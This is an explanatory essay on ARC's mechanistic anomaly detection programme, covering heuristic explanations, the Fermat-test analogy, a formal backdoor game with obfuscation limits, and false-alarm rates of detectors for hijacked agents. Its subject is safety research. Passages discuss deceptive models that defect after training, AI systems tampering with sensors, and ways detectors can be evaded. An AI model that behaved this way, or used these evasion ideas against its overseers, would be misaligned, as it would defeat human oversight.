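| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A locked door stops the thief | 0.29 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A dog scares the thief away | 0.009 | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
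| The camera shows a false picture | 0.001 | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |

At ε = 0.005, a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.995 of the cases. The set without the false picture accounts for 0.999, so it qualifies, but it explains nothing about a case of tampering. Any set without the dog accounts for at most 0.991, so every plausibly good set includes the dog, and cases in which the dog does its job are not flagged.

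At ε = 0.01, a set of reasons needs to cover only 0.99 of the total, so the detector may leave out the dog and flag cases involving the dog too. At ε = 0.0005, the set needs to cover 0.9995, so the detector must include the false picture and doesn't flag tampering. The rule separates the false picture from the three harmless reasons only if ε is at least 0.001 and below 0.009. People can choose such a value without knowing which reason is the bad one, but they need a good estimate of how clean their trusted set is.

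A harmless reason that is as rare as tampering will always cause a false alarm. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important mechanisms make the diamond appear safe, and ε is one in a billion. The detector can leave out any one mechanism, so it flags every case. ARC considers such errors manageable. People could make ε smaller by cleaning the trusted set further, or ask the AI for plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted cases do.

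Xu also argues that if new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, a mechanism that never appeared among the million is probably very rare. A mechanism that operates in 3 cases per million has a 5% chance of being absent. A detector could then flag every mechanism it has not seen and seldom raise a false alarm. But this limits the frequency of each mechanism separately, not of all unseen mechanisms together. With a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples contain at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of ordinary new cases would look anomalous. The argument therefore works only if models handle many situations with a limited number of general mechanisms, which Xu hopes they do. It also doesn't cover new cases from a different distribution, where a legitimate defence that the AI has just invented is unusual too.

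Real explanations will not divide neatly into reasons that operate one at a time. ARC therefore extends the rule to sub-explanations, which keep only some of the mechanisms in the full explanation. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.

ARC stresses that choosing a sub-explanation must be like choosing terms from a sum. Suppose instead that a sub-explanation could be any classifier that sorts cases into explained and unexplained. One such classifier accepts every trusted case and rejects only x\*. It accounts for the whole trusted set, so it is plausibly good, but it explains nothing about x\*, so the detector would flag every new case. If the detector looked for the most favourable sub-explanation, every case would pass, because a classifier can just as easily make an exception in favour of x\*. Choosing terms from a sum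 rules out such exceptions. A detector that leaves the locked door out of tonight's explanation has to leave it out of all the others, and then it can't account for 29% of the trusted set.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

Nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large predictor make diamonds persist. ARC is looking for a weaker standard, which it calls a heuristic explanation: an account of why a computation behaves as it does that further arguments can revise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base it on a default assumption. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the best guess is

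E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

and anyone who notices a relation can replace that guess with a better one.

Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond in 90% of the predictor's forecasts. Treating the cameras as independent by default, we would expect both to show it in 81% of forecasts. Suppose both actually show it in 90%. A heuristic argument might raise the estimate from 81% to 90% using the fact that both forecasts depend on one internal variable that tracks where the diamond is. This shared dependence is the mechanism that makes the cameras agree. If both cameras show the diamond on a new night when this variable puts it elsewhere, some other mechanism must be responsible.

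The same kind of reasoning is common in number theory, and it can give badly wrong answers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 1 were prime independently, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive numbers up to N that are both prime, or about 5,200 up to a million. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, all the known corrections together raise the same estimate by only about 30%. Without a proof, though, nobody can rule out an argument that would change it completely.

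To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues defined a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proposed proof of a statement. The estimate should be consistent with proofs, unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and the same whatever order the arguments come in. Christiano and colleagues listed six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all.

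A valid argument can make even a good estimator's estimate less accurate. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, so that the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who selects arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed. An automatic search for explanations would have to avoid this kind of biased selection.

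Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digits are known, each is estimated at 4.5, so the total estimate is 90. The estimator's prediction of its next estimate should also be 90, since otherwise it could have improved its current estimate already. Given that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5, and with all twenty digits it reaches the true sum of 78. The researchers also proved that, in one fairly simple problem, computing a linear estimator whose errors are unpredictable in a similar sense is #P-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists.

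### Detection without a theory of explanation

Erik Jenner, who studies the problem experimentally, describes a version of MAD that does not require this theory. Suppose the predictor contains a node S that is 1 when the predictor forecasts that the diamond will be safe, and a node T that is 1 when it forecasts a screen showing a false picture. A third node, O, is 1 if either S or T is 1. When O is 1, the forecast shows a diamond.

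People study this network only on trusted cases, where T is always 0. They find that S completely accounts for O, and they never learn what T does. When a new plan involves a screen, O is 1 although S is 0. Something outside the part they studied must have produced the forecast, so they raise an alarm.

They don't need to know what S means either. A program could search for the part of the network that accounts for the output on trusted cases, then raise an alarm whenever that part fails to account for a new output. Interpretability research usually tries to find such parts and make them understandable to people. Jenner's version only tries to find them, which may make the problem much easier.

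In general, the task requires a model, a set of trusted inputs, and new unlabeled inputs. The simplest detectors treat the model's activations as ordinary data and flag those that lie far from the trusted ones, for example by Mahalanobis distance. Because these detectors ignore how the network computes one activation from another, Jenner considers them somewhat unprincipled, but still sees them as baselines that better methods have to beat. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all their models and tasks.

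One reader raised the human simulator problem again: the part of the network that accounts for trusted outputs might compute what a person would believe rather than whether the diamond is there. That part would also account for the output when the camera fools everyone, so no alarm would go off. Jenner agreed that MAD needs something more when people can't check the cases that matter. It could still help with rare, serious failures that people can recognise with enough effort. They could then build a trusted set broad enough that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable.

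### Estimating what a network does without sampling

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its theoretical work into defining heuristic explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them automatically in trained networks. It expected the last of these to be very hard and perhaps impossible. In 2025 it turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output better than random sampling can (ARC, *Competing with sampling*, 2025).

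The goal comes from a plan for preventing rare disasters. Let M be a model and C a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers want to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over many inputs x and train the model to reduce it. Sampling is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough. But suppose developers analyze the networks and find that C returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

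ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on each of a hundred sampled inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without an explanation for the hundred results, a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts those inputs and keeps the estimate for all the others at 0. The difference matters for detecting hidden dangers because training can make a network look good in every case that people check.

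ARC believes that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network there should be an explanation, about as long as the list of its weights or shorter, that lets an estimator achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ Var / k

in roughly the time it takes to run the network on k inputs, where Var is the variance of the output. This is the squared error that k random samples give on average. (The full version asks for accurate answers to many related questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the one answer.) The explanation is for an algorithm to use, and people may find it as incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

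The clearest progress so far has been on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, over random inputs without running the network. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it.

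Tracking each neuron separately would not be enough. In a small logic circuit from the 2022 paper on independence, treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8, and the estimate is wrong because the two gates that feed the output share an input. Wu and colleagues therefore track quantities called cumulants, which describe the averages of the neurons, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, where more accuracy is needed, relations among larger groups.

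For networks of a fixed depth and width n, they prove that the best version is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, if the target error is small enough and the network uses polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat sampling over a wide range of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

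In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. Handling trained networks would be the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so it has no variable for a diamond and no separate mechanisms for safety and tampering. The result gives MAD a way to calculate how activations vary, but does not test whether such calculations can distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

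### The state of the programme in 2026

By June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had largely set mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aside while it studied why models perform well in the first place. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by Michael Winer, describes MAD as an optional part of the research programme that is "mostly on the back burner". Winer thinks a working version would solve deceptive alignment, where an AI behaves well only until it can get away with something else. But he cannot describe how it would work, and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He adds that many colleagues remain optimistic.

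ARC has also considered an easier problem in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. People train a fast model to give the same answers as a slow model they trust. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's, and the detector has to find such cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this. Suppose the fast model is a neural network that plays chess, and the slow one searches through every continuation of the game. They may often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

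Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* proposes mathematical conjectures for researchers to try to prove or refute. Others have moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

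Christiano, who had left ARC to work for the US government, returned to ARC later in 2026 as executive director. He plans to spend most of his first six months finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using those explanations to detect and correct misbehaviour. ARC would explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions.

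Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it below 50%. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

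Christiano still holds to the idea behind MAD, and expects explanations to help developers train a model on the causes of good readings, not just on the readings themselves. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all.

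## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires a test that runs in a reasonable time and can tell a safe diamond from a faked one by how the predictor arrives at its forecast. ARC's preferred plan assumes that such a test exists whenever two mechanisms are different enough. Christiano hopes this is true but has looked for cases where it might fail, and his best candidate comes from number theory.

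### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

A prime number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. If a number has hundreds of digits, trying every possible divisor takes far too long, but the Fermat test is quick. To test n, choose a random whole number a below n and find the remainder of aⁿ on division by n. The number passes if this remainder is a, or in symbols, if

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n).

The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every whole number a, and most other numbers fail after a few values of a are tried. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

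But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's little theorem states that if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. The same holds for any exponent that is a multiple of p − 1. For 561, the three values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of the three primes that does not divide a, and multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a. If one of the primes does divide a, both sides leave a remainder of 0. Since 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, so does 561.

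Mathematicians call such composite numbers Carmichael numbers. ARC notes that, like primes, they meet the condition that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. (A Carmichael number must also have no repeated prime factor.) A prime n meets this condition trivially, because its only prime divisor is n itself. 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

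There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever find one. They become a danger when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. In an extreme case, a search for a multiple of 17 above 17 that always passes can find only Carmichael numbers.

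A stronger test, Miller–Rabin, detects them. If n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), so it divides one of the factors. The only square roots of 1 are therefore 1 and n − 1. The test starts from aⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent. If n is prime, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1, and the first remainder other than 1, if there is one, must be n − 1.

For n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is composite. Its factors 33 and 17 can be found from 67 − 1 = 66, which is a multiple of 33, and 67 + 1 = 68, which is a multiple of 17. The test shows that 561 is composite for all but 10 of the 560 possible choices of a.

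### The same problem with cameras

The analogy carries over to the vault as follows.

| Numbers | Vault |
|---|---|
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond is safe |
| n is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| A search for an n with some further property | A search for a plan that defeats a skilled robber |
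| The Miller–Rabin test | An efficient test for tampering |

Efficient tests for primes exist, so the two mechanisms can be told apart in this case. Christiano worries that training might find the weak Fermat test and miss the stronger ones, as mathematicians did until the 1970s. The stronger tests are more complex, so they may be much harder to learn, and there is no obvious way to get to them automatically from the Fermat test.

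The example also weakens Christiano and colleagues' argument about the vault, that a predictor which forecasts a diamond *because* of tampering must represent the tampering somewhere. That holds for their Bayes net, where tampering has its own place in the network. But the Fermat test gives its result for 561 without computing the factors 3, 11 and 17, even though they determine that result.

In some other cases, a simple test separates the mechanisms. For example, the determinant of a 2-by-2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It is zero for the rows (0, 3) and (0, 6) because the first column contains only zeros, and zero for (2, 3) and (4, 6) because the two products are both 12 and cancel. If every nonzero entry is replaced with a random number, the first determinant stays at zero, while the second almost certainly becomes nonzero.

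Christiano wants a similar recipe for turning the Fermat test into a correct one. A short hint might specify which parts of the test to randomize. If the hint takes less information to specify than the Fermat test, learning the correct test might not be much harder than learning the Fermat test.

He sees the best chance in a test called AKS, which uses the fact that for a prime n,

(a + X)ⁿ ≡ a + Xⁿ (mod n),

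where X is a variable. For n = 5, the middle terms of the expansion have coefficients 5, 10, 10 and 5, which all vanish on division by 5. For n = 4, the coefficient 6 leaves a remainder of 2, so the equation fails. Setting X to 0 gives back the Fermat test, so the stronger test adds one ingredient to the weaker one. (For large n the expansion is too long to write out, so the test shortens it by treating Xʳ as 1 for some small r.) Nobody has shown how a program could find this addition without already having the relevant facts about numbers.

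### If no efficient test exists

If there is no efficient way to tell tampering from success for some predictor, then both MAD and training a reporter fail for that predictor. Even a perfect reward for honest answers would not help, because training cannot find a direct translator that does not exist. Interpretability fails for the same reason, since people could not compute the answer in time however well they understood the predictor.

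Other approaches to AI safety would also have difficulty. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. If the best plans come from an opaque predictor, the debaters can't tell the judge why its forecasts look good. They could refuse to rely on it, but their plans might then be much worse than those of less careful competitors. Christiano thinks hardened sensors could still help.

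The resulting AI would be very strange, because it could choose plans that tamper with the cameras, and carry them out competently, without "knowing" in any ordinary sense that it was doing so. Some people might not call this an alignment failure, since the AI has no knowledge to conceal. Christiano resists that argument while "knowledge" has no clear definition, because the vagueness makes it easy to exclude failures by definition, and people would lose control whatever anyone called it.

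He put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favour, he knew of no clear counterexample, and it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does and still escape every efficient test. But the claim covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and physics as well as neural networks, and most claims that sweeping are false. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms", because without a definition it is hard to search for counterexamples and any that are proposed can easily be explained away.

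### Detecting intent and checking understanding

If two mechanisms can't always be told apart, people might still be able to detect deliberate tampering, provided sensible plans almost never fool the sensors by accident. They could look for signs of intent in the part of the system that proposes plans instead of the part that predicts their results.

Prime numbers give some support to this idea. Random search rarely produces a Carmichael number, but multiplying 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 gives one whenever all three are prime. With k = 1, the product is 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program that uses this method has the factors in its memory, so anyone who can read that memory can tell that the number is not prime.

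But a planner may show no signs of intent. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two mechanisms, a planner may be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing them either. Christiano notes, however, that the primality example does not easily extend to planners, which suggests this may be a separate problem.

Developers could also try to verify that the model understands its situation. Being prime is close to an isolated fact about a number, whereas a diamond has a weight, a position, a history and effects on the objects around it. A predictor that works out how these fit together might be unable to confuse a diamond with a fake in the way that the Fermat test confuses 561 with a prime. Developers could monitor how easily the model answers questions about its surroundings, and stop relying on it if it began to struggle. The idea is still vague, as Christiano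 admits. It needs a definition of knowledge, a way to detect tampering that the AI knows about, and evidence that the AI would know about the tampering.

### A game with a hidden trigger

Backdoors offer a version of the problem that researchers can define exactly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game played with functions that output 0 or 1:

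1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance selects an input x\* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* that gives the opposite output on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each half the time, and has to decide which.

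The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on other inputs. The random choice in step 2 makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can try to reconstruct what f would have output. It fits a new function to a small sample of examples from the function it received, repeats this many times with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs. If the result differs from the received function's output, the defender raises an alarm. This works because a small sample is unlikely to contain an input where f and f\* differ, so most of the new functions resemble f.

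The result depends on the VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the guarantee for abstention. The defender's success rate is at least about 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% if d is 1,000 and the functions disagree on at most one input in a million. No defender can do much better in general. A class with VC dimension d can produce every possible pattern of outputs on some set of d inputs, so an attacker can flip one of those outputs and the resulting function will be as ordinary as the original. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of detecting the change only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

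Fitting the functions in this proof takes exponential time. A fast defender can use the same method if the class is easy to learn from examples, but some classes have better methods. Christiano and colleagues found one for decision trees, which compute an output by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Their defender runs the tree once, counts the tests, and raises an alarm if there were too many.

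To see why, suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and its input is made of random bits. Each end point that lies 20 or more questions deep is reached with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, so the chance of reaching any of them is below 0.1%. If f reaches its output on the trigger after j questions and f\* after k, then f and f\* also give different outputs on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to all of those questions. Such inputs make up at least 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ of all inputs. If ε is 1 in 2⁴⁰, j + k must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, j is almost always below 20, so k is above 20 and the alarm goes off.

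This defence responds to how the function processed the input, as MAD should. But looking for rare events inside a computation does not always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on exactly one input. When the formula is run on random inputs, every step inside it receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no single step looks unusual. The rare event becomes visible only when someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, so a detector might have to find that form first.

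Cryptography limits how reliably mechanisms can be told apart in general programs. Under standard assumptions, a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently distinguish it from any other scrambled program of similar size with the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues use this to prove that an attacker can change a program's output on a single input so that any fast defender can detect the change barely better than by guessing, even when given the trigger and the complete program. A defender with unlimited time could detect it. Cryptographers had already shown that a fast defender with no suspicious input to examine may be unable to tell whether a model contains a backdoor at all.

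### Watching the training

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to an AI that behaves well in training and later acts against people. Here, f is a model that always cooperates, and x\* is an input on which the deceptive model f\* does not. If the two models disagreed often, training would remove the difference, so ε is probably small enough for detection to be possible in principle.

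The voting method looks less promising here, because nothing selects the trigger at random. A deceptive model chooses when to defect through careful reasoning, and new models trained to imitate it might reason the same way. The center is therefore more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how a model reaches its output, since a model that checks whether it is still in training has to carry out that check somewhere.

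Scrambling could hide even that. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise construction in the proof, but people already find most trained networks hard to read. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can observe the whole training process. In the proof, anyone with the attacker's secret key can easily detect the trigger, and records of how the weights changed during training might help the developer in a similar way.

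By 2026, this had become part of the Alignment Research Center's main plan. Winer describes monitoring a network throughout training, recording each structure as it forms, and using these records to predict how the finished network will behave. He believes this is necessary for detectors that still work against a model optimised to fool them. A developer who kept only the finished weights might have to train the model again.

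It is unclear what the notes should contain. Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the entire network. But this short description is useless in practice, because learning anything about the network from it requires repeating the training. Winer suggests supplementing it with a series of longer programs, each faster than the last. He acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

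### Whether every coincidence has a reason

These plans assume that there is some structure to record. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, which says that any seemingly outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, he would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. It would also be an outrageous coincidence if a network with random weights forecast millions of pixels correctly, so the principle suggests that there is a reason when a trained network does.

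The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

If a circuit shuffled its inputs at random, this would be absurdly unlikely. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

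(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about 1,024 of the million or so inputs should produce such an output, and the probability that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has it for a reason.

More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice acts as an explanation, and the program tests whether it is convincing. Unlike a proof checker, the program may accept some circuits that lack P. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, the same reasoning gives it about a 37% chance of having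 P. Advice that points out the untouched bits makes P unsurprising, so the program should accept the circuit even if it lacks P.

Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The 99% version is much weaker, but the Alignment Research Center suspects that even if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

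Not every surprising fact needs a reason. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect about ten to occur, and these need no explanation. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than such a count predicts.

The evidence so far is modest. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports experiments in which one method of generating small circuits with property P produced circuits whose structure made the reason for the property obvious. The reasons might be harder to find in larger circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of those versions would also refute the original. Neyman notes that proving that every checking program misses some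 circuit with property P would be enough to refute the conjecture, even without an example of a circuit that has the property for no reason.

Even if the conjecture is true, the question about mechanisms remains open. A forecast may have a reason, but tampering and success may still share that reason, or a detector may be unable to tell their reasons apart quickly. For example, 561 is composite, but there is a good explanation of why it passes the Fermat test. A false conjecture would be a bigger problem, because a detector might then have no explanation to check a new forecast against. The center says that in that case it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and move to other research.

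### What would settle the question

A general proof first needs a definition of "distinct mechanisms" under which tampering is distinct from success. Someone could argue, for instance, that primes and Carmichael numbers such as 561 pass the Fermat test for the same reason, because both satisfy the condition on p − 1. That would remove Christiano's best example, but they would then have to explain why a real diamond and a perfect fake count as two mechanisms when a prime and a Carmichael number do not.

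An automatic way to strengthen the Fermat test would be good evidence, though not a general proof. The method would have to work from the test, an explanation of why primes pass it and a short hint, without built-in facts about numbers. Christiano chose this case because it looks the most hopeless, and says that success would make him noticeably more optimistic. For backdoors, Christiano and colleagues pose a similar challenge, which is to find a fast defence for shallow circuits, where the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard assumptions, nobody can learn these circuits efficiently from examples, so a defence would need another approach.

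A counterexample would be a function that produces the same output through two clearly different mechanisms, where no efficient test could tell which one had operated. Telling them apart would have to be infeasible even for someone given a hint as long as the function's description. A scrambled program doesn't meet this standard, because its secret key provides a test, and whatever process created the program had access to the key. Mathematicians cannot yet prove that kind of difficulty, so the example would probably rest on an unproven assumption, as most of cryptography does. To be a problem for the vault, the example would also have to resemble a physical object more than a prime number does, since a fake diamond has to match the real one in every respect that affects the predictor's forecasts.

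## Telling tampering apart from harmless novelty

A detector that can tell any two mechanisms apart may still be of little use, because an unfamiliar mechanism can be either tampering or a new way of protecting the diamond. If the detector flags both, people must either forbid new defences or get used to ignoring alarms.

### Three ways for the diamond to look safe

Christiano described this difficulty in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The diamond can appear safe for three reasons:

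1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the normal reason the diamond appears on camera is that nobody has touched it. A detector that can distinguish tampering from this reason can probably distinguish a clever defence from it too, since neither occurred in the trusted set. ARC's conservative rule for choosing among explanations does not help, because a detector that can leave tampering out of its explanation of the trusted set can just as easily leave out the clever defence.

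Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, thought that most important uses of AI would be like this. For example, someone who asks an AI for a safe cure for a cancer has no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not be healthy for the normal reason. In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu similarly said that the diamond in the vault should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be there for any reason.

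Limiting what the detector examines is one way to get closer to this. Filan imagines that the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond safe only by winning a game of chess. The AI has never had to think about chess, so a detector that monitors its planning might raise a false alarm. Xu would leave out the planning and examine only how the chosen actions lead to a picture of a diamond. But those steps include whatever saved the diamond, which in this case is a victory over the devil and is also new.

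### What false alarms cost

Suppose one case in 100,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 95% of tampering with a false alarm rate of 1%. Ten million cases then include 100 with tampering. The detector catches 95 of them and raises almost 100,000 false alarms, or about 1,050 for each true one. In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π · D / [π · D + (1 − π) · F],

where π is the share of cases with tampering, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. In this example it is about 0.1%. Catching all the tampering would hardly help, because there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

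In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of intrusion detection systems. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces a later version of the calculation, in which a site's computers produce a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the system detects every intrusion, about two thirds of alarms are genuine at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% are genuine at one in 1,000. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms long before the genuine share fell that low.

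The 1% false alarm rate in the vault example is realistic for that field's recent history. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors of this kind still had false alarm rates of around 1%, and very few got as low as 0.1%.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's actions. In the test sets that mixed normal records with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the records, far more than most users would expect to encounter. The paper also tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the records were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. If one record in 100,000 were an attack, the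 same error rates would give about 25,000 false alarms for each true one.

The share of alarms that were genuine also depended heavily on the kind of harmless behaviour in the test. Some of the harmless records were "hard negatives", which are difficult to distinguish from attacks. Changing only the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless records made the share of genuine alarms vary from 3.9% to 11.7%.

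The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test involved tools from the training data, because new tools produced inputs that some detectors had not been trained to handle. Detectors trained on one collection of records did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. A language model trained on neither collection, which checked whether each action served the user's request, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second collection. At a 2% attack rate, however, its standard decision rule would raise more than nine false alarms for each true alarm.

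An average false alarm rate can therefore be misleading. A detector might raise an alarm on 1% of ordinary nights but on every night when the AI uses a new defence. If the detector screens plans before anyone carries them out, scattered false alarms do little harm, because the AI can propose another plan. But if only a new kind of defence can stop a particular robber, the detector may reject every plan that works.

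### Finding where two causes meet

Christiano sees no way to define "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for a good reading when there is only one sensor. After a quiet night, the diamond is still in place, it reflects light, and the light forms a picture. Each step is part of the normal reason for the picture, and nothing singles out the step people care about.

A second sensor can help distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose a camera watches the diamond, which sits on a pressure plate that records its weight. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a defence stops the robber, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. If a robber fakes both readings, they have separate chains of causes, neither of which includes the diamond being safe. The proposal is to trace the two readings back to their nearest common cause.

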